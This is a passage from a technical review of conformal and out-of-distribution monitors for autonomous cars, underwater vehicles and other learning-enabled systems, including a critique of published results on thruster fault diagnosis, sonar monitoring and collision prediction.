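Ramakrishna and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.97, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of OOD images detected. The delay can explain most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Each scene has 260 frames, 234 of them after the change. A detector that misses the first 12.6 of those and makes no other mistake scores 0.97. The same delay in a scene twice as long would give a higher score, so this score can't be compared with F1 scores from other experiments.

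The paper also gives a "minimum sensitivity" of 96%, which would normally mean that the detector caught at least 96% of the OOD images for each feature. But the paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall, so sensitivity as the paper defines it is the share of flagged images that were OOD. The swap doesn't affect the F1 score.

The scenes were very limited. The car moved at 0.5 m/s, slower than walking pace, so a 20-second scene covered just 10 m of road. It would travel half a metre during a one-second delay, compared with 27 m for the braking car. The researchers ran each scene 20 times, but the repetitions added little variety.

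The replacement driver was also better than any that a real car could have. CARLA's autopilot takes the information it needs directly from the simulator instead of the camera, so rain can't affect it. A real car would have to rely on radar, a human driver or an emergency stop, each of which can also fail in bad weather. Ramakrishna and colleagues did not test those alternatives or report how many crashes the switch prevented.

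## How have conformal monitors been used on underwater vehicles?

The published tests of conformal monitors on underwater vehicles all appear to have taken place in simulators, and the best documented one does not involve images. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) used a monitor to check a neural network that diagnoses faulty thrusters on a BlueROV2, a small underwater robot. A pilot normally steers the real robot through a cable, but the simulated one follows waypoints or a pipeline on its own. The monitor's output determines whether the vehicle changes how it uses its thrusters, whereas in most of the car experiments an alarm changed nothing.

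### A network that diagnoses thrusters

The BlueROV2 has six thrusters. Two control its depth, and the other four, mounted at 45 degrees, drive and turn it. If seaweed partly blocks one of those four, the vehicle veers off course. The software can correct this by weakening the thruster on the opposite side, but it needs data on which thruster is faulty and how much thrust it has lost.

The diagnostic network takes 13 inputs: the commands to the six thrusters, their six rotation speeds and the commanded change of heading. It assigns these inputs to one of 22 classes. Each of the four horizontal thrusters has five classes, one for an efficiency below 50% and four for the ten-point ranges between 50% and 90%. Another class covers a fault in either vertical thruster, and the last means every thruster is at 90% efficiency or better.

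If a thruster is at 63% efficiency, the correct class is 60–70%, and the software sets its partner to 65%, the middle of that range. If the network reports an efficiency below 50%, the software shuts down both thrusters, since a thruster tangled in a fishing net isn't safe to run. The vehicle then has half its horizontal thrust. For a vertical thruster, the software only gives a warning, and the vehicle surfaces if the warning persists.

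A wrong diagnosis can therefore shut down two healthy thrusters, which is why the network's output needs a second check.

### One p-value for each possible diagnosis

The monitor uses inductive conformal prediction (ICP), not the anomaly test (ICAD) used on the cars' camera images. ICAD gives an input one p-value. ICP gives it 22 here, one for each class, and each measures how strange the input would be if that class were the right one. The calculation has five steps:

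1. A Siamese network turns the 13 signals into 16 numbers, called an embedding. Its training moves the embeddings of readings from the same class together and those from different classes apart.
2. For each class, the monitor stores the average embedding of the training readings, called the centroid.
3. For a new reading x with embedding v, the score of class y is the distance from v to that class's centroid μ, divided by the distance to the nearest other centroid:

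   α(x, y) = d(v, μ_y) / min d(v, μ_j), over all classes j other than y

4. The p-value of class y is the share of calibration scores at least as large as α(x, y). Each calibration score uses that reading's true class.
5. The credibility of the network's diagnosis is the p-value of the class it picked. The confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other 21 classes.

High credibility means the reading looks typical of the diagnosed class, and high confidence means no other class fits. The formula omits the "+1" correction, but with about 19,500 calibration readings this makes almost no difference.

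If the new reading and the calibration readings are exchangeable, the p-value of the *true* class falls below 0.05 at most about one time in 20. This limit does not directly apply to how often the network picks the wrong class or how often a diagnosis that passes the check is wrong.

The monitor is also not designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. For example, none of the 22 classes covers two thrusters failing together. If the embedding of such a fault is far from every centroid, its distances to the nearest two are similar, so the best score is close to 1 and credibility is low. But the training only separates the known classes, so the embedding could instead fall near, say, the centroid for a mild fault in one thruster, and credibility could then be high.

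### Accepting or rejecting a diagnosis

A component called the assurance evaluator combines the two numbers:

k = 0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence

It accepts the diagnosis if k is above −0.1. Stojcsics and colleagues chose the weights using eight simulated test sequences. For each pair of weights, they computed k for every reading and tried each value as the threshold. Each threshold has a coverage, the share of diagnoses it accepts, and a risk, the share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. They kept the weights with the lowest average risk along the curve. The engineer then picks a point on the curve based on how many errors and rejections are acceptable for the mission.

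The table works through two diagnoses with invented distances and p-values. In both, the network reports that the front left thruster is at 60–70%.

| | Clear reading | Ambiguous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centroid of the diagnosed class | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Distance to the nearest other centroid | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Score of the diagnosed class | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Its p-value (credibility) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
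| Score of the runner-up class | 4.0 | 1.11 |
| Its p-value | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| k | 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24 | 0.09 − 0.28 = −0.19 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

The software adjusts the thrusters after accepting the clear reading, but after rejecting the ambiguous one, it treats the vehicle as healthy and waits for the next reading. A rejection therefore doesn't make the vehicle operate more cautiously, and it delays the response to a real fault.

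### Why does confidence count against a diagnosis?

The weight of −0.3 means that the evaluator is less willing to accept a diagnosis when confidence is high, which is the opposite of what the definition suggests. (The description of the method has the weights between 0 and 1, but the search that produced the results ran from −1 to 1.)

This usually does little harm because of how the score works. Only the class with the nearest centroid can score below 1. Suppose the nearest centroid belongs to the true class for 92% of calibration readings, which is about the diagnostic network's accuracy. Then only 8% of calibration scores are 1 or more, and no class except the nearest can have a p-value above 0.08. Whenever the network picks the nearest class, confidence is between 0.92 and 1. Because confidence varies so little, the rule in effect accepts any diagnosis with a credibility above about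 0.2.

When the two networks disagree, this rule can accept a diagnosis because the evidence against it is stronger. Suppose the diagnostic network reports a healthy vehicle with a credibility of 0.01, while the embedding lies near the centroid for a damaged rear thruster. If the p-value for the damaged thruster is 0.4, confidence is 0.6, k is −0.17, and the evaluator rejects the diagnosis. If the p-value is 0.8, confidence is 0.2, k is −0.05, and the evaluator accepts it. Such cases may have been too rare in eight sequences to affect the search, but an engineer who reuses the design should drop the confidence term or add a rule that rejects disagreements.

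### How many wrong diagnoses get through

Stojcsics and colleagues tested the evaluator on simulated missions with sharper turns than the training runs. They report 98.37% recall and 93.85% accuracy, with 12.54% of diagnoses rejected, compared with 84.05% for both recall and accuracy from the network alone.

The evaluator's three figures are exactly consistent if recall is the share of correct diagnoses that it accepts, and accuracy is the share of all diagnoses that are either correct and accepted or wrong and rejected. By that definition, a network with no evaluator has a recall of 100%, not 84.05%, because it rejects nothing. The apparent rise in recall from 84% to 98% therefore compares two different quantities. It is fairer to compare the share of diagnoses that were correct, which was 84.05% for all the network's diagnoses and 94.5% for those that the evaluator accepted.

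The same arithmetic gives the outcomes for every 10,000 diagnoses under each rule that the study tried.

| Rule for accepting a diagnosis | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 8,405 | 0 | 1,595 | 0 |
| Network's softmax output above 0.99 | 1,803 | 6,602 | 73 | 1,522 |
| Credibility above 0.6 | 7,702 | 703 | 60 | 1,535 |
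| Evaluator, k above −0.1 | 8,268 | 137 | 478 | 1,117 |

The row for credibility uses that rule's published recall and accuracy. Those figures imply a rejection rate of 22.4%, so if they are correct, the published rate of 29.5% is wrong.

The evaluator rejects 70% of the wrong diagnoses and under 2% of the correct ones. But the plain credibility threshold looks better for this vehicle, because it accepts an eighth as many wrong diagnoses and its extra rejections do little harm when a new reading arrives every second. The evaluator accepts a wrong diagnosis about once every 21 seconds, or four times in a typical mission. Many of these may be harmless, such as a thruster at 69% assigned to the 70–80% class, but the study doesn't separate them from errors that shut down healthy thrusters.

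The comparison with softmax is weak because it includes only one threshold, 0.99, which rejects four outputs in five. A lower threshold might have done much better.

### Flaws in the calibration

The training data came from 349 simulated runs of 300 seconds, recorded once a second. The researchers dropped the first 20 seconds of each run, while the software was starting up, which left almost 98,000 readings. They shuffled these and put 80% in the proper training set and 20% in the calibration set. Readings taken a second apart in the same run therefore ended up in different sets. Splitting the data by whole runs would have prevented this leakage.

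The results are consistent with such a leak. The network was right on 92.5% of training readings and 92.6% of calibration readings, but only 84% of readings from the new missions. Stojcsics and colleagues attribute the drop to the sharper turns, which may well explain part of it.

They also used the calibration set as validation data while training both networks. If they used it to decide when to stop training, the networks were partly fitted to it. The effect is probably small with 19,500 readings and one such decision, and the shuffled split is the more serious problem.

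The reported recall is direct evidence that the p-values had lost their usual meaning. If the mission readings had been exchangeable with the calibration readings, about 43% of correct diagnoses would have had a credibility above 0.6, given the 92% assumed earlier. The recall implies that 92% did. Either many scores were tied, which raises p-values, or the missions contained more easy readings. Credibility is still useful for ranking diagnoses, but a threshold of 0.6 no longer corresponds to a known error rate.

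### What the missions gained

The final test covered 20 simulated faults, five levels in each horizontal thruster, with three missions per fault. In every mission the vehicle had to pass five waypoints within 150 seconds. The researchers ran the missions once with the diagnosis and thruster adjustment switched off and once with them on.

| | No fault | Fault, no adjustment | Fault, with adjustment |
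|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished missions | not reported | 27 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Average time to finish | 88.67 s | 90.55 s | 88.21 s |
| Average distance off course | 1.69 m | 5.75 m | 1.63 m |

The paper contains two slips. One sentence attributes the six failures to the vehicle without fault diagnosis, but the detailed results show that they occurred on the vehicle with fault diagnosis. The summary table also swaps the figures for "no fault" and "with adjustment". The detailed results average 88.21 seconds and 1.63 m for the adjusted vehicle, which matches the text but not the summary table.

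The 1.63 m average also leaves out the two faults for which no mission finished, while the 5.75 m figure includes every fault. Over all 20 faults, the adjusted vehicle was 1.99 m off course on average, which is still an improvement of about two-thirds.

In one mission, the front left thruster dropped to 41% after 50 seconds. The network identified the fault within a second, the software shut down both front thrusters, and the vehicle reached every waypoint. Without this adjustment, the vehicle couldn't make its last right turn. On average, the adjustment came 2.42 seconds after the fault. It took between 1.4 and 2.1 seconds for severe faults and 8.4 seconds in the slowest case, a rear thruster at 86.5%. That delay matters little because a vehicle with such a mild fault finished its missions even without the adjustment.

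All six remaining failures involved a rear thruster at 41%. The system diagnosed those faults within about two seconds, so the response to them probably caused the failures. With both rear thrusters off, the vehicle could not complete the course in time.

These missions show that the whole fault-handling system works in the simulator, but not how much the conformal monitor adds to it. Measuring that contribution would require a third set of missions in which the software acts on every diagnosis without checking it. The study does not report how many needless adjustments the software made on a healthy vehicle. The test faults, at 41%, 56.5%, 66.5%, 76.5% and 86.5%, all lie well inside their classes, so the missions never tested a thruster at 60%, where two diagnoses are almost equally good.

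Needless adjustments did occur. Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy* describes a later version of the monitor that eliminates most of the false fault reports, but it gives no figures. Using several readings could improve the monitor, because a damaged thruster stays damaged. The Vanderbilt dissertation *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning Enabled Components* combines p-values over successive inputs to compute credibility and confidence, and compares ways of combining p-values that remain valid for sequential data.

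### Monitoring the sonar that follows a pipeline

The simulated BlueROV2 also has an input monitor, which is more like those on the cars. To follow a pipeline, the vehicle uses side-scan sonar, which sends sound out to both sides and builds an image of the seabed from the echoes. A neural network labels the parts of this image, and the software calculates the pipe's position from the labels. The training labels distinguish pipeline, seabed, other objects such as a shipwreck, and areas without data, such as acoustic shadows.

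The monitor checks whether the sonar image resembles the network's training data. When the monitor's output starts to rise, the vehicle slows to its minimum forward speed. If the output rises further, the software stops estimating the pipe's position. Once the output returns to normal, the software resumes the estimate and the vehicle speeds up again. Under a separate rule, if the vehicle has not detected the pipe for 120 seconds, it circles until it finds the pipe again. This delay is long enough for the vehicle to pass over buried sections.

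A two-stage response suits an uncertain alarm better than a single switch. The first threshold, for slowing down, can be low enough to react early because slowing down needlessly wastes only time and battery charge. The threshold for no longer estimating the pipe's position can be higher, since the vehicle may then lose the pipe.

It is unknown how well the sonar monitor works. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, shows the step in which their software builds a monitor for a trained network, with "Pipe Visibility Lost" as the example. Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, list an underwater vehicle among the tests of ICAD and name four kinds of network for computing the score, including the VAE and deep SVDD. The slides illustrate a pipeline inspection and a lost pipeline, but don't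 state which score the vehicle used, how many losses the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm. They do give an area under the ROC curve of about 0.85 for another test, on airport images with people as the unfamiliar class.

Losing sight of the pipe may also be a poor test of an anomaly detector. When the pipe is buried, the image shows only ordinary seabed. If the training data include stretches of bare seabed, the monitor should not raise an alarm, even though the vehicle can no longer locate the pipe.

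The narrower a network's training data, the more inputs will be unfamiliar to it. *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier simulated vehicle from the same group, which followed a pipe by camera. Its training data came from 24 runs over a flat, empty seabed, along pipes with one bend each, so a rock or a second bend would have been new to its network.

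### Combining several monitors

A pipeline inspection can go wrong in several ways at once, so an operator with five monitors needs one overall judgement. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues start from a mathematical proof that the vehicle is safe if certain assumptions hold. They propose monitoring each assumption and combining the results according to the logic of the proof.

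Three assumptions always matter for the pipeline vehicle: that it is in a state the proof covers, that it responds to commands as the model predicts, and that its estimates of the pipe's distance and direction are accurate to within a known error. When the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the estimated distance to it must also be accurate and the detection must not be false. When it has detected nothing, the only further requirement is that it hasn't missed an obstacle. (The published formula attaches the last two conditions to the wrong situations, which contradicts the accompanying explanation.) Ignoring assumptions that don't currently matter keeps the overall confidence from being needlessly low.

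The same researchers tested a simpler version in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021). A simulated vehicle heads towards a pipe and must turn sharply to stay between 10 and 50 m from it, the range of its side-looking sonar. On average, a steering fin sticks in a third of the runs. One monitor estimates the probability that the vehicle's position and heading are within the region covered by the proof. The other checks whether the last four observations fit the model of how the vehicle moves. The simplest way to combine their outputs is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

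In 194 runs, the product of the two monitors' outputs predicted whether the vehicle would stay within range for the next 30 seconds only slightly better than the better monitor alone. The area under the ROC curve was 0.82 for the product and 0.80 and 0.66 for the separate monitors. A Bayesian combination reached 0.92, but it needs data from runs with both monitors, labeled with which assumptions held. As an estimate of the chance of safety, the product was off by 11 percentage points on average and was 18 points too high in its worst range. Squaring the product removed the overstatement but raised the average error to 24 points.

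The method works as a warning of danger because the assumptions were closely tied to safety. When one of them failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. An unfamiliar sonar image may be a much weaker sign of danger.

Neither of these monitors is conformal, although Ruchkin and colleagues note that a conformal monitor could serve as a component. Its p-values would first have to be converted into probabilities, because p-values average only 0.5 under normal conditions, and the product of two independent ones would average 0.25 even when nothing is wrong. Platt scaling, which the researchers use to correct monitor outputs, could do this, but it requires examples of the assumption failing as well as holding.

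*ReSonAte* (2021) uses a monitor's output to estimate the risk of a collision during a mission. It multiplies how often a threat occurs by the probability that the vehicle's protection against it fails. If obstacles appear twice an hour and the vehicle avoids 95% of them, the estimate is 0.1 collisions an hour. If the monitor's output rises to a level where the vehicle avoids only 60%, the estimate becomes 0.8. In the main example, a simulated car, one of the inputs is a conformal monitor's martingale, and the relationship between its value and the failure probability was estimated from 300 simulated scenes. The results for a BlueROV2 inspecting a pipeline are preliminary.

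### Nothing yet from open water

No one appears to have published a trial of a conformal monitor on an underwater vehicle in the sea or in a tank, or any new conformal work on such vehicles in 2025 or 2026. Stojcsics and colleagues planned to move their software to a real BlueROV2, and Vanderbilt University describes the software as prepared for the hardware, but the demonstrations are simulations.

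The thruster monitor could fail in water in a way that simulation may not reveal. Its 13 signals include the speed of each propeller but not the vehicle's actual motion. A propeller with a broken blade can turn at its normal speed while pushing less water. The signals would then look healthy, and the monitor could accept a diagnosis of "no fault" with high credibility. A trial with deliberately damaged propellers would quickly show whether this happens.

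Real sonar is noisier than Vanderbilt's simulated sonar, which is built on a simulated laser sensor. On a real vehicle, the sonar monitor would therefore have to cope with more noise as well as changes in the environment. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a review, identifies noise and scarce training data as the main threats to the reliability of neural networks that process sonar data.

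Trials of this kind are practical. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) describes tests of a learned controller on a BlueROV2 Heavy in a harbour in Marseille. The obstacles existed only in a computer model of the harbour, to protect the robot, but the water, the vehicle and the errors in the vehicle's estimated position were real. A conformal monitor could run alongside such a controller without affecting it, and a few days of normal runs would give a first count of the monitor's false alarms.

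## Does an out-of-distribution alarm mean that the vehicle is about to fail?

In the painted-line experiment, the detectors raised an alarm in all 105 attacked runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The driving network may respond correctly to an unfamiliar image, and even a wrong response may do no harm.

The 36 alarms were correct, since the lines were on the road in every run. No crash followed, but the attacks used line positions chosen to cause traffic infractions, so some of these cars may have left their lane. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether the images alone are enough to tell the two kinds of attack apart. Single images are probably not enough, because the outcome also depends on the car's speed and on how soon the network recovers.

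### A foreign input, a wrong output and an unsafe vehicle

An output is wrong if it differs from the correct answer by more than the designers allow. A vehicle is unsafe if it is breaking a safety requirement, such as a minimum distance to obstacles, or can no longer avoid breaking it. In the rainy braking run, a foreign input led to a wrong output and then to a crash, but each of these events can also happen without the others.

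Networks often give correct answers on inputs that differ from their training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the photographs in CIFAR-10 in three steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original photographs to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. If a monitor flagged every photograph at the first step, about four in five alarms would be for photographs the classifier got right.

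Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, give a similar example with a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these settings produced motions that were very improbable under the training distribution, yet the pole and cart stayed well within their safety limits. Stronger gravity and some pole lengths did cause failures, while changes in the pole's mass made little difference on average.

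Errors on familiar inputs are more dangerous, because an input monitor raises no alarm. One classifier in Guérin and colleagues' tests even misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a network can fail on rare inputs even when conditions have not changed, because a finite training set contains so few of them.

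Whether a perception error endangers the vehicle depends on the situation. Sinha and colleagues imagine a delivery drone that fails to detect a bird of an unfamiliar breed. A collision is unlikely if the bird is far away, but if the drone is flying fast and fails to detect a nearby tree in a single image, it may be too late to avoid the tree. A vehicle can also be unsafe when its network is correct. If a pedestrian steps out 5 m in front of a car doing 50 km/h, detecting the pedestrian will not prevent the collision.

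### The case for monitoring errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's real job is to stop wrong outputs, so researchers should judge it by how many it stops. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. An ideal monitor would reject every input outside this scope, so it would differ between networks, whereas an ideal OOD detector depends only on the training data. Some camera monitors weight pixels by their influence on the network, which brings them slightly closer to this ideal.

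Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector to measure how much detecting unfamiliar images differs from detecting the network's errors. They mixed three familiar image collections with foreign images, which showed new classes of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained tiny changes designed to fool the network. Using two network designs, they tested 54 combinations. The network gets every image of a new class wrong because it has no correct label to give. Even when the foreign images were all of this kind, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in the median case, because the network also made errors on familiar images. It missed more with the other kinds of foreign image.

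The share of errors missed could be far higher on a road, because the missed errors are those on familiar images, and a large part of the images in these tests were foreign. Suppose that 1% of a car's frames are foreign, and that the network gets all of those wrong along with 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 frames, 100 are foreign errors and 495 are familiar errors, so a perfect OOD detector misses 83% of the errors. But the 495 may be brief and scattered, while the 100 probably come in a row, as in a rainstorm, and are more likely to cause a crash. Error counts alone therefore don't show which monitor would prevent more accidents.

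The choice of target also affects which detector performs best. Of the six detectors that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of foreign images. It stores the range of internal features that the training images produce. Leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost the same precision.

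A conformal monitor could use the same method if an engineer calibrated it only on held-out images for which the network's output was accurate. The limit ε would then apply to new inputs that the network handles correctly, where an alarm is unnecessary.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the opposite criticism of existing detectors. Many of them use a classifier's internal features or class scores, so they test whether an image produces an unusual representation or a low-confidence prediction, and an out-of-distribution image may produce neither.

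### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor, none of them conformal, on a small neural network that looked for the runway in 2,212 synthetic images of landing approaches. The operating-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the approved range. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training.

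The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway. The table gives the results per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct detections rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
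| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the network would have been wrong on about 20% of the rejected images. An OOD alarm in this test therefore gave almost no information about whether the network was wrong. The model-scope monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor with less than half the needless rejections, but it still missed four errors in five. Together the three monitors caught about half the errors and rejected 39% of the images the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that this reduces availability too much for a safety-critical system.

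The OOD monitor was crude, and its training images showed only 22 runways, while the test images showed 79 others. A more sophisticated monitor trained on broader data might do better.

The model-scope monitor lost its advantage when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With moderate noise, the network was wrong on 60% of the images. The OOD monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. The model-scope monitor caught just 6% of the errors, and only 20% of its rejections were errors, far worse than random rejection. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor relies on the network it watches, so a disturbance that affects the network also affects the monitor. The monitor may also have missed errors because it checks the boxes that the network draws, and a network that misses the runway may draw none.

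In the heaviest fog, the network found the runway correctly in 71% of the images, but the OOD monitor rejected 95% of all the images. Most of those rejections were unnecessary if the monitor is meant only to catch the network's errors. Rejecting nearly everything may still be the right policy, because few pilots would want to rely on a runway detector that is wrong 29% of the time.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check, on the network's internal features. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, calls for monitoring a system's input, its output and its "situation representation", the network's internal representation of the scene. Under the proposal, the system would discard a prediction if the features that the network's final stage relies on are absent, even if the image looks normal and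 the output looks confident.

### Why monitor inputs at all?

The main reason to monitor inputs rather than failures is that a monitor that learns to recognise failures needs examples of them, and a well-built vehicle produces few. Some of the worst failures also have causes that nobody anticipated, so they couldn't have been labelled in advance. An input monitor needs only normal data, and it can react to fog or a bicycle without an example of either.

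However, some error monitors need no failures either. Guérin and colleagues built their model-scope monitors from the network's own training data. Testing such a monitor requires labelled images, but not accidents. Failure labels can also come from ordinary human driving rather than crashes. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) recorded how far a driving model's manoeuvres departed from those of human drivers, then trained a predictor of those departures.

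A conformal warning can work with only a few examples of failure. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses the conformal test to limit missed failures instead of false alarms. In the simplest version, a model scores how dangerous each situation looks, and the engineer collects N situations that ended badly and sets the alarm threshold at their lowest score. If the next bad situation is exchangeable with those N, the chance that it scores below all of them and gets no warning is at most 1/(N + 1). Keeping the miss rate to at most 5% therefore takes only 19 failures, which can come from a simulator. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects.

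*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the idea to a quadcopter, using data from 25 unsafe flights. A nearest-neighbour score can use all 25 for calibration, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. With a random forest classifier, ten of the flights had to be reserved for calibration instead of training, which raises that minimum to 1/11, or 9.1%. Adding safe flights reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

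By this method, the 69 painted-line crashes would support a miss rate of 1.4%, but the guarantee would cover only crashes of the same kind, with painted lines on right-hand corners. It would not cover a crash in fog, which is not exchangeable with them. An input monitor isn't guaranteed to catch that crash either, but it has a reasonable chance, which is the best argument for having one.

### Sets of possible labels

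For a classifier, conformal prediction can limit errors directly. Boursinos and Koutsoukos compute a p-value for each possible label, as the underwater thruster monitor does, and keep the labels whose p-value is at least ε. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration data, the set omits the true label at most about a fraction ε of the time. A set with several labels raises an alarm.

A smaller ε sets a stricter limit on errors and causes more alarms, because it leaves more candidates in the set. For a photograph of a 60 km/h speed-limit sign, the set contained 50, 60 and 80 km/h when ε was between 0.001 and 0.004, only 50 and 60 km/h between 0.004 and 0.006, and only the correct label between 0.006 and 0.0124.

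Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested the method on three datasets. The first contains 5,456 readings from the 24 ultrasound sensors of a robot that follows a wall by choosing among four movements. The second contains 7,501 one-second recordings of five political leaders, with household noises added. The third contains 26,640 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table shows results for a fast score that compares an input with the average of each class. The last two columns use the smallest ε that gave no calibration example more than one label.

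| Dataset | True label omitted at ε = 0.01 | Several labels at ε = 0.01 | Smallest ε without multiple labels | True label omitted at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-following robot | 0.2% | 45.8% | 0.062 | 7.1% |
| Speakers | 1.5% | 14.8% | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Traffic signs | 1.2% | 8.7% | 0.038 | 3.8% |

The error rates are close to or below ε, but the robot takes nine readings a second, and at ε = 0.01 the monitor would raise an alarm on about four of them. If ε were large enough to remove the alarms, the prediction set would omit the correct movement about once every 1.6 seconds.

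A slower score did much better on traffic signs. It used features from an ordinary sign classifier and compared each photograph with the nearest training image of each class. With this score, an ε of 0.003 was enough to remove the alarms, and the error rate was 0.3%. But the monitor took 24 ms per photograph instead of 0.6 ms and used 1.4 GB of memory instead of 38 MB.

The limit ε applies to the error rate over all inputs, although Boursinos and Koutsoukos describe it as the error rate of single-label predictions. For the robot, 46% of readings get several labels at ε = 0.01. If all of those sets include the right movement, any errors must be among the other 54% of readings. Errors on 1% of all readings are permitted, so the error rate within that 54% could be as high as 1.8%.

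The limit also doesn't hold for foreign inputs. A sign from another country may resemble one German class and get a single, wrong label. An empty set suggests a foreign input, but the monitor doesn't reliably produce an empty set for such inputs.

The vehicle can still act on a set with several labels. If the limit is either 50 or 60 km/h, the car can drive at 50. It can also classify the sign again as it gets closer and the sign appears larger. Boursinos and Koutsoukos suggest querying the sensors until a single label remains, because one frame may hold only part of the information. However, each new frame is another chance to get a wrong single label, so the error rate of the final answer may exceed ε.

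### Predicting the collision itself

Several of the researchers who built CODiT and the prototype detector later joined Lin in arguing against relying on OOD detection alone. Their monitor predicts whether the vehicle will soon break a safety rule, whatever its inputs look like. For a rule about distance, it works as follows:

1. From the vehicle's last five positions, speeds and headings, a neural network predicts the next five.
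2. The monitor finds the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtracts the distance that the rule requires. The result is the predicted safety margin.
3. It compares earlier predictions with what then happened and sets an allowance C that covers most of the overestimates.
4. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than C.

Suppose that a model car must stay 0.3 m from the walls and that its closest predicted approach is 0.45 m. The margin is 0.15 m. If nine out of ten recent predictions were too high by no more than 0.2 m, C is 0.2 m and the alarm sounds.

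The adaptive conformal update raises C whenever a prediction turns out too optimistic by more than C. This is the safer direction, because a higher C makes alarms more likely. In an anomaly detector, by contrast, the same update silences the alarm during lasting fog.

Many of the extra alarms are false, so Lin and colleagues add incremental learning. The monitor saves the stretches of driving it predicted badly. The software later groups them by similarity of motion and trains a new predictor for each group. On the next drive, the monitor uses whichever predictor best matches the recent motion, and it keeps the original one for familiar conditions.

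Lin and colleagues tested this on two simulated vehicles. The first, a one-tenth-scale racing car called F1Tenth, drove around a square corridor using 21 laser beams, and they pushed its inputs out of distribution by removing beams or adding noise. The second, a larger race car, learned to drive with one other vehicle on the track and was then tested with up to five. In the table, recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

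| Monitor | F1Tenth car, five beams missing | F1Tenth car, strongest noise | Race car, five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | recall 48%, precision 100% | recall 79%, precision 97% | recall 82%, precision 71% |
| With adaptive allowance | recall 56%, precision 92% | recall 96%, precision 61% | recall 97%, precision 54% |
| With allowance and incremental learning | recall 94%, precision 76% | recall 98%, precision 79% | recall 98%, precision 59% |

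The full monitor missed few violations, but 41% of its alarms on the race track were false. Its results also come from conditions covered by its extra training, which for the F1Tenth car took 2,000 to 4,000 passes through data recorded with the faulty sensors. A vehicle that encounters a fault for the first time has only the adaptive allowance, and with that allowance alone the monitor caught just 56% of violations when five beams were missing.

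The full monitor gave its warnings 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead on average, close to the maximum of five. Five steps would be too few for the emergency braking system, because they last only a quarter of a second, during which the car travels about 7 m. Even hard braking from 97 km/h takes more than three seconds, so the monitor would need to predict nearly 70 steps ahead, and its predictions would be less accurate.

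The guarantee is an average over a run. With the settings Lin and colleagues used, C covers the overestimate on at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For 200 steps, that is 79.5%. The uncovered steps may come at the worst moments. Lin and colleagues' plots show sudden drops where driving is difficult, such as at sharp corners.

The monitor also assumes error-free knowledge of the vehicle's state, the map and the obstacles, but in the rainy braking run the network misjudged the distance to the obstacle. If a collision predictor used the same estimate and it was 11 m too long, the predicted margin would look safe until just before the crash. The predictor would need radar or another independent source of distance.

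### Known failures and new conditions on an inspection robot

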